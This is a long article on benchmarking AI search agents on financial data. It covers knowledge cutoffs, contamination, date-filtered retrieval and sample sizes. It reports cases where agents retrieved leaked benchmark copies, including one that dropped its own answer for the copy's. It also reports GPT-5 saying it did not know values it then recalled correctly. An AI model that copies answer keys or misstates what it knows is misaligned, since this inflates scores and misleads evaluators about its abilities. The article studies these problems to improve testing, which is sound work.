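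The obscurity filter matters less for exact figures than for news. A model can't recall even Starbucks' latest quarterly revenue if the company published it after the model's training data ended, and guessing it to the last digit would be very difficult. Choosing small companies still helps delay when models learn the answers.

### When the questions expire

A question about a recent fact becomes an ordinary fixed question once models train on later data. For GPT-6 Astra, this may already have happened to the LiveBrowseComp question about the film from March 2026. The whole LiveBrowseComp set is also public on Hugging Face, which adds a risk of contamination. Similarly, the Finance Agent Benchmark's rule of using documents from 2024 onward no longer ensures that its facts are newer than a model's training data.

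Questions probably expire gradually, because a model may not retain a fact it has seen only once or twice. The best way to track this is to repeat the closed-book test for every new model. Wang and colleagues plan to repeat it once a year for EvoBrowseComp and remove questions that most leading models can answer without tools. Questions that only one or two models have memorised would remain, so those models would keep an unfair advantage.

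### What renewal costs

Zhang and colleagues spent about $700 on a release of LiveNewsBench with more than 1,100 questions, including 340 for testing. They promise a new release every quarter. EvoBrowseComp took about 40,000 GPU hours, or 50 per question.

LiveBrowseComp relies on human annotators, who earn about $9.60 an hour. If three people spend 30 minutes trying and failing to solve each question that is kept, this check takes about 500 hours and costs about $4,800 for the whole set. The builders also had to pay for writing the questions, the other checks and the work on rejected questions.

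Automatically generated questions are cheaper but contain more mistakes. A human reviewer rejected about 15% of the LiveNewsBench questions that had passed every automatic check. In a sample of EvoBrowseComp questions, 87.8% passed all three human checks. These errors may have little effect on model rankings, since the six models that Zhang and colleagues compared ranked the same on the full test set and on the human-verified part.

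Benchmark developers can also reuse questions that experts write for other purposes. *JFinBench* takes its questions from new editions of Japanese certification exams, including one published in May 2026. But a new exam can include questions about old rules. Wu and colleagues raise this objection to benchmarks that collect new questions without checking whether the underlying facts are also new.

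Questions about company accounts are well suited to being renewed regularly because US-listed companies generally report every quarter. Benchmark builders could replace every question four times a year and keep the same templates.

### Comparing scores from different editions

If an agent scores 40% on the spring edition and a newer agent scores 45% on the autumn edition, the newer agent may be better, or the autumn questions may be easier. Even small revisions to a benchmark can change scores. When *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) retested GPT-4 on a corrected version of a workplace benchmark, the same model's score rose from 49% to 57%.

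*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends keeping the rules for writing questions, calibrating their difficulty and retaining a set of anchor questions that appear in every edition. The anchors show whether a change in scores comes from the agents or from the new questions. *xbench* (2025) proposes putting editions on a common scale with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The simplest version is the Rasch model, which gives the probability of a correct answer as:

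P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the agent's ability and b is the question's difficulty. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses this model to set a scale with anchor questions and then place new questions on that scale.

Anchor questions work badly when models can memorise answers. They have to stay the same across editions, so later models may memorise them, and the higher scores would be mistaken for greater ability. Testers can instead link the editions by running an old agent on the new questions. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) connects benchmarks from 2024 to 2026 in this way, using models tested in several periods.

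Suppose the old agent, which scored 40% on the spring edition, scores 30% on the autumn one. If all the questions within an edition are equally difficult, then under the Rasch model the new agent's 45% in autumn is equivalent to about 56% in spring. The real improvement would then be about 16 points instead of 5.

This works best with open models, because testers can keep an exact copy, while companies may withdraw or change commercial models. The old agent also has to use the same search tool as before, or a change in the search engine could look like a change in the difficulty of the questions.

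## Testing only on periods after a model's knowledge ends

A set of recent-fact questions is built at one time, but the models tested on it have different cutoffs. A tester can instead find the date when a model's knowledge ends and draw every question from facts published later. The time after that date is the held-out period. For GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023, it could cover all of 2024 and 2025, and the answers would be fixed and easy to check. To compare several models on the same questions, the held-out period has to start after the latest cutoff among them.

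The method needs a reliable end date for the model's knowledge and enough questions after that date to tell a good agent from a mediocre one. Starting the test period later reduces the risk of memorised answers but leaves fewer questions. Most of the evidence comes from forecasting research, because a forecast of a past event is worthless as a test if the model has memorised the outcome.

### How FinDendro finds the boundary

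*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026. It has 1,353 monthly economic figures, 540 month-end share prices from 50 large companies, and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's target interest rate. The answer key uses figures as first published and share prices as originally quoted, which avoids the stock-split problem that may have distorted GPT-4o's results for Apple.

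The measurement has five steps:

1. **Ask for the value.** The model has no tools and chooses from four values spaced about one typical monthly change apart. For US inflation in June 2023, the options are 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%.
2. **Remove questions that persistence can answer.** If a figure barely moved, a model can pick the right option by repeating last month's value. This works for 47% of the numerical facts, so only the other 1,007 count. The June 2023 question stays in. Inflation had been 4.0% in May, so a model repeating that figure would pick 3.4%, but the answer was 3.0%.
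3. **Balance the interest-rate questions.** The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged in 78% of months. Qian and colleagues therefore average the accuracy for rises, cuts and unchanged months, so that always answering "unchanged" scores only a third.
4. **Work out the chance level.** With 1,007 four-option questions and 333 three-option ones, guessing gives (1,007 × 0.25 + 333 × 0.33) / 1,340, or about 0.27.
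5. **Find where accuracy falls.** The boundary is the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above a threshold T.

The threshold lies halfway between chance, C, and the model's own accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020, B:

T = C + ½(B − C)

A model that scored 0.87 on the 2015–2020 facts would have a threshold of 0.57. At that point it still recalls about half the share of facts that it did at its best. The measured boundary therefore falls partway through the decline in recall, and a held-out period that starts the next day could include many facts the model has memorised. Qian and colleagues advise leaving a margin after the boundary.

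| Model | Measured knowledge boundary | Date the model gives when asked | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Third quarter of 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Third quarter of 2024 | July 2024 | None published |
| GPT-4o | First quarter of 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Second quarter of 2021 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

Llama-3.3-70B does no better than chance on questions about periods after mid-2021, two and a half years before its stated cutoff. A tester who relied on the stated date would lose all the possible questions from those years. But none of the three stated cutoffs was too early, so relying on them would have wasted questions without letting in memorised answers. Measuring the cutoff is most useful for a model such as DeepSeek-V3.2, which has no stated one.

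The early boundary for Llama may not apply to other kinds of figures. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B, an earlier model with the same stated cutoff, for monthly changes in US payrolls, which FinDendro does not cover. The model's average error was 9.5% over the nine years before the cutoff and 223% afterwards. Even if all the error before the cutoff had fallen in the last 29 months, after mid-2021, the average for those months would have been only about 35%, still far below 223%. The model evidently remembered many payroll figures from a period in which its successor did no better than chance on FinDendro. A cautious tester would measure the boundary on the same kind of figure that the benchmark uses, and start the test after that boundary or the stated cutoff, whichever is later.

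The boundary also depends on the threshold. Moving the threshold from half to a third of the way between chance and B shifted the boundary by at most three months for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but the estimates for GPT-4o were less stable. Even after its boundary, GPT-5 got 33% of the facts right, above the chance level of 27%. It may have memorised a few later facts or guessed by extending a trend, and the persistence control does not rule out such guessing.

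### Asking the model what it knows

It would be simpler to ask the model which answers it knows and test it only on the rest. To test this, Qian and colleagues had the model choose from a list in which each value appeared twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and a best guess.

GPT-5 reported knowing 38% of the facts, but it gave the correct value for 76% of the controlled ones when asked for the value alone. It also gave the correct value for 61% of the facts it had reported not knowing. For example, it reported not knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021, then gave the correct price, $55.51, as a guess. The gap was widest for share prices, where it reported knowing 5% of the values but gave 59% correctly.

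A filter based on these claims would do little to remove memorised answers from a test. It would keep 46% of the facts from before GPT-5's boundary, and GPT-5 would still get 75% of those right from memory. Two small Qwen models instead overstated their knowledge. They claimed to know roughly 70% of the facts but got only 36% to 37% right, so the same filter would remove many questions they could not answer.

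GPT-5 would score lower from memory on a benchmark that requires exact figures than on these multiple-choice questions. The filter would still be unreliable, because the model's claims don't distinguish the facts it can recall from the ones it can't.

### Telling a model to answer as of a past date

Another shortcut is to tell the model to ignore everything after a chosen date. If this worked, any past period could serve as a held-out test. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked it for US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. They counted an answer as right if it was on the same side of 2.5% as the actual figure.

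| Where the instruction appeared | Right, up to 2010 | Right, after 2010 | Answers given after 2010 | Answers declined after 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's standing instructions only | 97.6% | 98.0% | 50 | 1 |
| User's question only | 98.8% | 66.7% | 18 | 32 |
| Both | 97.6% | 69.2% | 13 | 38 |

When the cutoff date was imposed only in the system prompt, GPT-4o was as accurate after that date as before it. By comparison, it scored 40% on quarters after its real cutoff in a separate recall test, which covered only about six quarters. Imposing the date in the question had more effect, but mostly because the model declined to answer. The lower scores for that placement are based on 18 and 13 answers.

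FinDendro shows the same problem with more facts and newer models. One of its dated prompts says "Assume that today is May 31, 2023" and then asks for a prediction of June's inflation. For GPT-5, adding the date reduced claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, but accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. Llama-3.3-70B stopped claiming any prior knowledge, and its accuracy stayed at 41%. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed prior knowledge slightly more often with the date, and its accuracy also barely changed. The instruction mostly changed how the models described their answers, so a researcher reading GPT-5's output could mistake recalled answers for excellent predictions.

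In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) used a different method that does not require knowing whether a forecast is right. They gave a model the current interest rate, growth and inflation, told it to ignore anything after a date three years earlier, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. They then repeated the request with the same numbers but a date of February 2030. A model that follows the instruction should treat both versions alike, since it has the same economic data and is supposed to know nothing else about either date.

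The researchers collected 100 forecasts per version for each of 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025. They tested three open models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, and all three failed for interest rates, inflation and growth. The gaps were especially large around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Given the figures from November 2008, the models usually identified the start of a recession. When the same figures were dated 2030, their responses put more emphasis on inflation.

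A model might fail the test because it reacts to the date itself, not because it used later information. Qwen3's growth forecasts did vary with the month. But when Eliseev and Seleznev compared several future dates with one another, the differences were mostly much smaller than those between the real and fake dates. A second version of the test, with the imposed cutoff moved up to the forecast date, produced a more direct example of a model using later information. Forecasting from August 2008, Qwen3 mentioned the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

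### Why the answers alone cannot settle the matter

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that better wording can't fix this. Their argument compares the model that exists with one that nobody has built. Let θ be the parameters of the existing model, and θₜ the parameters it would have had if its training text had stopped at date t. Let Q be a question about something that happened after t, and P an instruction to ignore later information. The researcher sees

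y = δ(θ, Q, P)

where δ stands for the process that turns parameters and a prompt into an answer. What the researcher wants is the answer the date-limited model would have given without any such instruction:

Y* = δ(θₜ, Q)

The instruction changes the prompt but not the model's parameters θ. Suppose the model correctly answers yes when asked whether growth will exceed 2.5%. The date-limited model may also have said yes, in which case the instruction worked, or it may have said no, in which case the real model remembered the outcome. The observed answer y is the same in both cases, so the date-limited model's answer Y* cannot be inferred from it. Economists call a quantity like Y* non-identified.

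A wrong answer is just as ambiguous. It may be a genuine but poor forecast, or the model may have recalled the outcome and answered as if it had not. Either could explain the drop to 69% in the table above. The same ambiguity applies to models retrained to "forget" later events, if researchers can examine only their answers.

The proof makes no assumptions about how instructions work, so its conclusion is rather strong. Y* can be any answer, however unlikely. In practice, some explanations are much more plausible than others. Nobody forecasts growth over 12 years with 98% accuracy, so the instruction almost certainly failed in that test. The argument has more force in ambiguous cases, such as a respectable accuracy of 65%.

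Search tests differ because the correct answer does not depend on what anyone could have known at the time. But telling an agent to "use only what you find" has a similar problem, because an agent that cites the right filing may have remembered the answer and searched only to confirm it. Testing on a period after the model's knowledge ends avoids this, because the model has no memory of the figures.

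### Hiding names and dates

Masking means replacing company names, dates, places and numbers with placeholders. This removes cues that might prompt a memory, so the model has to work from the remaining text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked chief executives' opening statements from earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, and asked GPT-4o to identify the company and quarter.

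| Masked earnings calls | Company identified | Quarter and year identified |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 100% | 93.2% |
| Meta | 100% | 2.0% |
| Microsoft | 100% | 1.4% |
| Amazon | 85.3% | 4.0% |
| Largest third of companies | 65.8% | 8.1% |
| Smallest third of companies | 30.9% | 5.8% |

The model also identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from a statement about production delays, tax changes and a large order. These results show that masking often fails to hide the company. They are weaker evidence that the model remembered what happened next, since it usually got the quarter wrong. In a related test using a month of masked headlines, GPT-4o identified the company more often when the headlines came from after its knowledge cutoff (29%) than from before it (21%). General knowledge of a company's business is apparently enough to recognise it.

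Masking hides a company's identity better in shorter texts. Given one masked headline about a company in the largest tenth of the market, GPT-4o named the right company 7.5% of the time. That is about five times the rate of random guessing, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have been right 7.0% of the time. Failure to name the company does not prove that masking worked, because the model may still recognise the industry or the state of the economy.

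Masking causes a more basic problem in a search benchmark, because an agent can't look up the total assets of "company X" on "date Y". A question could instead describe the company indirectly, as some browsing benchmarks do, but once the agent had worked out which company it was, it could still recall the figure.

### Models trained only on older text

A model trained only on text from before a chosen date cannot have memorised anything published later. Researchers have built several such models for historical tests. Qian and colleagues tried 11 versions from three families, TiMaGPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT, with training cutoffs from 2014 to 2022. The ChronoGPT and DatedGPT models have about 1.3 to 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

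All 11 models scored between 25% and 30% on FinDendro both before and after their cutoffs, and none showed a statistically detectable difference between the two periods. The models probably exclude later information, but FinDendro can't confirm this because they did not know the earlier facts either. They also struggled with the format, often choosing the first option whatever the question, so the researchers had to compare the probabilities that the models assigned to each value instead.

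Poor recall would be a serious weakness in a forecasting model, which needs background knowledge, but would matter less in a search agent. A model that knew no company figures but used search tools well would be almost ideal for a search test, because nearly every correct answer would have to come from the tools. The current date-limited models are unlikely to use search tools well if they cannot reliably choose from a list. Larger ones may do better. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, mention a newer date-limited model with 4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

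This would still not help a firm choose between commercial agents. Researchers can use a date-limited model to check whether a benchmark's questions are answerable by search alone, but the model's score is weak evidence of how well GPT-6 Astra searches.

### How many questions the period has to supply

A held-out period may be free of memorised answers and still be too short to rank the agents. Suppose one agent can answer 70% of all questions of a certain kind and another 60%. On a small sample, the worse agent may come out ahead by luck. If each agent answers its own random sample, the number of questions needed per agent is approximately:

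n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 70% and 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 350 questions per agent.

Fewer questions are enough if both agents answer the same ones, because some will be easy for both and others too hard for both. Only questions that one agent gets right and the other gets wrong show a difference between the agents. The last column below assumes that a quarter of the questions are of this kind.

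| True success rates | Questions per agent, separate samples | Questions, same set for both |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 90 | 47 |
| 70% and 60% | 350 | 190 |
| 70% and 65% | 1,370 | 780 |

These numbers are hard to reach with economic statistics, because a year contains only four quarterly growth figures and twelve monthly inflation figures. Company accounts are a much better source, since hundreds of companies publish new figures every quarter. One question about each of 350 companies would be enough to detect a 10-point difference.

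Taking many questions from a few companies is less effective. An agent that can't find a company's report will probably miss every question about that company. If each company supplies 10 questions and results within a company have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average score is 2.8 times (1 + 9 × 0.2) as large as with independent questions. A set of 350 questions then carries about as much information as 125 independent ones.

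Sample size also matters when researchers use a held-out period only as a check. They often report results for a long period inside the training data, then show that accuracy was "similar" on a few later cases. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that such a check can easily miss memorised answers. For example, suppose an agent's true accuracy is 70% on a very large set of old questions and 60% on new ones. With only 50 new questions, the standard error of the new accuracy is about 7 points, and a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the drop only about 42% of the time. If there are enough later questions to be informative, the main result should be based on them.

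### Questions whose answers do not exist yet

Researchers can be sure an event falls after a model's knowledge ends by collecting the model's forecasts before the event. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* with LiveMacroEval, which covers 16 US economic indicators. Agents with web search estimated each figure every hour, from the last week of the month being measured until the official release. For example, they would start estimating March inflation at the end of March and stop when the government published the figure on April 10. Before the release, neither the models' training data nor any website could contain the official figure.

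The main test covered releases from December 2025 to early May 2026. The researchers compared the agents with the median estimate in Bloomberg's survey of professional economists, which serves as the market's consensus. They scored each agent, giving more weight to indicators that usually move the stock market. A score of zero means the agent did as well as the consensus, and a positive score, up to a maximum of 1, means it did better. GPT-5 scored +0.004, in effect a tie. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen models scored below zero. The agents did better than the consensus on some measures of production and housing, and worse on consumer prices.

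In a later run, from July to August 2026, the researchers compared ways of setting up Claude Sonnet 4.5. A single agent scored −0.080 and one with a financial data plug-in scored −0.055, but this difference could be due to chance. A team with a separate researcher and verifier scored +0.020.

The number of hourly estimates overstates the sample size. GPT-5 made 1,423 simulated bets that all depended on a single growth figure. Zhao and colleagues call the small number of releases a main limitation and say they can't remove it without going back to historical data.

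The agents also continued for five days after each release, and their estimates quickly settled on the official figure. In the forecasting test, this served only to check that estimates had to stop before the release. In a search benchmark, finding the published figure is the task, so a question can open only after the release. A tester could use the same release calendar and ask each question an hour, a day and a week after publication to measure how soon an agent finds the new figure.

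### Looking for signs of memory in the results

Gao and colleagues offer a test for researchers who already have results from inside a model's training period. They first ask the model whether a company's share price rose or fell on a given date, with no news or other context, and allow it to answer "unknown". They then read off the probabilities the model assigns to each answer and add up the two that commit to a direction:

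L = P(up) + P(down)

A value near 1 means the model has high confidence in its memory of the day. For example, Kodak's shares soared on July 29, 2020, after news of a large government loan, and Llama-3.3-70B gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999 when given only the company's name and the date.

The next step is a regression, which estimates how an outcome Y varies with the model's forecast F, with L, and with the two combined:

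Y = β₁F + β₂L + β₃(F × L) + error

A positive β₃ is the sign of look-ahead bias, because it means the forecasts work better on the days the model seems to remember. Across 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023, a forecast one step more favourable went with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher when L was 0, and 0.30 points higher when L was 1. Forecasts of companies' capital spending showed a similar but statistically weaker pattern.

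A positive β₃ could have another cause. Models tend to remember days that received heavy coverage, and headlines may be more informative on those days even to a reader with no memory of them. To address this, Gao and colleagues repeated the test on data from after the model's cutoff, and β₃ was no longer statistically significant. But L was almost exactly zero for every case in that period, and β₃ is hard to estimate when L varies so little. The result is consistent with their explanation but adds little support for it.

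L also measures whether the model commits to an answer, not whether the answer is right. For Llama-3.3-70B, L stays well above zero until the stated cutoff of December 2023, although the model's accuracy on FinDendro falls to chance after mid-2021. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the model may keep answering confidently about a period it remembers poorly, and the two tests cover different facts.

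A search benchmark could use the same idea by checking whether an agent with tools does better on questions it can also answer without them. A better score on those questions could have causes other than memory, because figures for famous companies are easier to find as well as to remember.

A drop in the score after the cutoff is a simpler sign that many testers look for, but it does not prove that a model memorised answers. The newer questions may also be harder or their sources less well indexed, as with LiveSearchBench's 2025 facts. Eliseev and Seleznev describe another cause, which they call context bias. A model knows the background to events in its training period as well as the events themselves, but it lacks some of the background to later events. An agent might then search less well because it has not heard of a merger or a change of company name, even if it never memorised any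 answers.

A second agent can help separate these causes, provided its knowledge ended before both periods began. Suppose the first agent scores 72% on questions from before its knowledge ended and 58% on questions from after, while the second agent scores 55% and 49% on the same questions. The second agent could not have memorised the answers from either period, so its 6-point drop is an estimate of how much harder the newer questions are. The remaining 8 points of the first agent's 14-point drop would then come from its lack of memorised answers and background knowledge for the newer period. This estimate assumes that the change in difficulty affects both agents equally, and it needs more questions than a comparison of two scores.

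### Setting a held-out period for a search benchmark

Suppose a tester wants to evaluate GPT-6 Astra in December 2026. Its stated cutoff is April 30, 2026. With a three-month margin, the held-out period would start on August 1 and include the many third-quarter company reports published in October and November.

The tester should go by the date a figure was published, not the date it describes. Suppose a model's training data ends at the end of April. Many companies publish their first-quarter accounts in May, so their figures for March 31 are newer than the training data. Others publish in late April, so their figures may be in it. Leaving a gap between the cutoff and the earliest publication date tested removes most of these borderline cases.

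Running the model closed-book on the chosen questions directly tests whether it can answer them without searching. If it answers none of 350 correctly, the tester can be 95% confident that its true closed-book score on such questions is below about 0.9%. If it answers 30 correctly, the knowledge boundary may be wrong, or the figures may be too easy to guess from earlier ones. This check is more relevant than FinDendro's boundary because it uses the benchmark's own questions and margin for error, but it can still miss memorised answers that the model would recall only after seeing a search result.

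The tester has to repeat this for every new model and after every update, since a company may change a model without changing its name. A comparison that includes a model trained on text up to September 2026 would have to start at least two months later than one limited to GPT-6 Astra and older models. With the same three-month margin, no held-out period would be left in December, and the tester would have to wait for the next round of company reports.

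## Answers that leak through the search tool

A held-out period controls for what the model remembers, but the search tool can still leak answers in two ways. The tool may return a copy of the benchmark with the answers attached, which researchers call search-time contamination. In a test that places the agent in the past, the tool may also return pages written after the test date, which causes look-ahead bias.

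### When the agent finds the answer key

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, ran three search agents from the company Perplexity on three public benchmarks and logged every page the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if any of those pages was a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

| Benchmark | Subject | Questions where an agent found a copy |
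|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | 3.4% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 1.9% to 4.2% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 1.0% to 1.2% |

Han and colleagues summarise these rates as about 3%, although SimpleQA's was closer to 1%. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in an uploaded copy of the test, and gave the copy's answer instead.

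On Humanity's Last Exam, the agent Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate on contaminated questions than on the rest. Those questions might have been easier, so the researchers asked them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on the contaminated questions fell by about 15%, which is good evidence that the copies had helped. But losing 15 points on 3.4% of the questions lowers the overall score by only about half a point.

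These rates are rough because the software looked only for certain names in web addresses, so it missed any answers on blogs, forums or other dataset sites. For Humanity's Last Exam, it searched Hugging Face addresses for the letters "hle", which would also match a dataset with "athlete" in its address. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page in these 2025 tests, possibly because their search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. Newer tools may not have that limitation.

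### A leaked question is not always a leaked answer

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, divided leakage on six medical benchmarks into three levels:

- **Benchmark metadata:** the search results include a web address connected with the benchmark, such as a dataset page or an exam-preparation site.
- **Question context:** the agent opens a page that contains the question's wording or source passage, but not the answer.
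- **Explicit answer:** the agent opens a page that contains both the question and the answer.

Only explicit answers reliably improved the results. The table shows how often the open agent Tongyi DeepResearch found them, and its accuracy just before and just after.

| Benchmark | Questions with an explicit answer leak | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24.3% | 19% | 79% |
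| MMLU, medical questions | 7.7% | 18% | 82% |
| MedQA | 2.7% | 8% | 90% |
| MedXpertQA | 0.9% | 8% | 48% |

The jumps look larger than they are, because the researchers counted the agent as wrong whenever it had not yet offered an answer.

Wang and colleagues report that leakage inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This appears to be the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 where they detected no leakage (20.8%). But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149, which could have added at most 2 points to its score. The rest of the gap may be because the 77 questions were harder.

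A high leakage rate can also have little effect on the score. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, yet it scored 99% with web search and 97% without. Leaks can inflate scores more on a benchmark such as FinSearchComp, where models answer few questions correctly without search.

Another agent, Valyu, had no leaks on MedQA but a 78% leakage rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in the medical database PubMed. Valyu appears to search that database. In a search benchmark, the agent is supposed to find the source document, so a tester has to distinguish Starbucks' results release from a page that reprints the benchmark's question about it.

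### FinSearchComp's public answers

Neither study tested a financial benchmark, but FinSearchComp's fixed questions are clearly exposed. The dataset's licence allows anyone to republish it, and one Hugging Face user has already copied the full data file that Hu and colleagues released. Blocking Hugging Face would not be enough, because they also released the data on GitHub.

If agents found the answer key for 1% to 3.4% of the 391 fixed questions, they would have the answers to about 4 to 13 of them. Each question is worth about 0.26 percentage points, so one leaked answer could reverse the order of MiroThinker-H1 and GPT-5.2, whose scores differ by 0.1 points.

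The live questions do not leak this way, because the dataset does not store their answers. An agent that found and ran the code for requesting a price would get the right answer, but only by fetching current data.

Testers can look for leaks by searching the agent's log for the benchmark's exact wording. A company filing contains the total assets but not the question "What was the total assets of Starbucks as of September 27, 2020?" If a retrieved page contains that question, the tester can block the page and run the question again. This check would miss a translated or reworded copy.

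Han and colleagues also examined other common safeguards. Some developers add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets others recognise the dataset and exclude it from training. Others require users to request access before downloading. Neither worked against copies, because people had re-uploaded the datasets without access controls and, in some cases, without the canary string.

### Searching the web as of a past date

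Time-limited retrieval should exclude answer keys as well as later news. If a tester allows only pages from before FinSearchComp's publication, the agent can still find Starbucks' 2020 accounts but should not find the benchmark. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the date on which the test takes place.
2. Restrict the search tool to documents from before that date, using either a date filter or an archive of saved pages.
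3. Let the agent search and answer.
4. Grade the answer against what was public on the chosen date.

In the earlier Starbucks example, an agent placed on October 15, 2020 should therefore answer that the company has not yet published the figure.

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. They set the cutoff to the day each question opened, collected roughly 100 pages per question, and had a language model check each page for information from after that date.

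| Result despite the date filter | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with a major leak on at least one page | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with the answer on at least one page | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The information got past the filters in several ways:

- **Later edits.** A missile database first published in 2017 passed a 2021 cutoff, although its owners had since added launches up to 2023.
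- **Sidebars.** A 2016 article about North Korean missiles carried a link to a story from December 2023, and the link's preview revealed the answer.
- **Wrong dates.** A page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
- **Missing events.** A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which implied that no war had occurred by 2024.

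Similar leaks could occur in finance. A company profile may keep its original date while the page's owner updates the revenue figure every year. An agent in a test set in 2020 would learn that a company kept paying its dividend if it found a dividend table that runs to 2025 and shows no cut.

Tests set further in the past are more exposed to leaks, since older pages have had more time to change. About 46% of Google's results contained later information for cutoffs in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% for cutoffs in 2025.

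A search engine can also leak information through its ranking, even if every page predates the cutoff. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally known only during the pandemic. In a financial test, a search for banks with a 2022 cutoff might rank Silicon Valley Bank unusually high because it failed in 2023. A simple keyword search or an older ranking model would avoid this but probably find fewer useful pages.

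### How much the leaks help

El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.242 when it read pages without later information and 0.108 when it read pages with major leaks.

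This experiment probably overstates the effect in ordinary use. It covered only 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer, and in the leaky condition the model read only the leaking pages, about five per question. Normally it would have to find them among roughly 100 results.

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) make a more realistic comparison. Starting on September 14, 2026, they recorded search results for 150 prediction-market questions whose outcomes were still unknown. For 60 of the questions, they repeated the same searches after the outcome was known. The table shows how often the later results virtually stated the outcome.

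| Search service | Without a date filter | With a date filter |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily | 87% | 60% |
| Exa | 90% | 92% |
| Serper, which returns Google results | 73% | 43% |

The search results recorded in advance had a leak rate of 10%, mostly because of false alarms or outcomes that were effectively public already. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.224 with those results, but 0.137 with Tavily's filtered results and 0.080 with Exa's. The pages that leaked answers included company earnings releases, which a financial search agent looks for.

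A stricter filter that rejected undated pages would remove most of the evidence, because only 36.8% of the documents in Tao and colleagues' collection had a date. Of the dated documents, 6.7% had a date later than the day the researchers retrieved them.

Testers can apply a date limit far more reliably to company filings on EDGAR than to the open web. EDGAR records when it received each filing, and a company that corrects a report normally files a separate amendment instead of overwriting the original. But an agent limited to EDGAR would have no access to news or market data, so the test would cover less of an analyst's work.

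### When the correct figure changes

Suppose a company reports 2023 revenue of $58.4 million on February 20, 2024. In August it discovers that it recorded some sales too early, and on August 14 it restates the figure as $55.9 million. Its revenue for 2022 was $52.0 million. The correct answers depend on the test date:

| Test date | 2023 revenue | Growth from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| January 31, 2024 | Not yet published | Not yet known |
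| March 15, 2024 | $58.4 million | 12.3% |
| September 30, 2024 | $55.9 million | 7.5% |

An agent in the March test that answers $55.9 million has used information from after the date limit. If the answer key allows only for rounding, the grader will mark the answer wrong, even though the figure is now the better measure of the company's revenue. If the tester instead takes the answer key from a current database that shows only the restated figure, an agent that respects the date limit will lose a mark for giving the right answer.

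Paleka and colleagues cite the real case of Enron, an energy company that drastically restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases no longer show the original figures.

Hu and colleagues try to avoid figures that are likely to change. For official statistics that may change anyway, they either accept a range of answers or specify a reference date. A range is fair to agents that find different versions, but it can't show whether an agent respected a date limit. In the example, a 5% margin around $58.4 million would include both revenue figures.

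The question therefore has to specify which version of the figure it means. "First reported" always means $58.4 million, while "according to information available on September 30, 2024" means $55.9 million. An answer key for this kind of test needs to store both figures with their publication dates.

### Frozen document collections

Testers can keep changes to the web from affecting results by having every agent search the same saved documents. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this for 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model each question and its answer, and had it search for pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence. To make the search harder, the researchers split each question into about seven simpler ones and added pages that Google returned for them. The collection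 has 100,195 documents.

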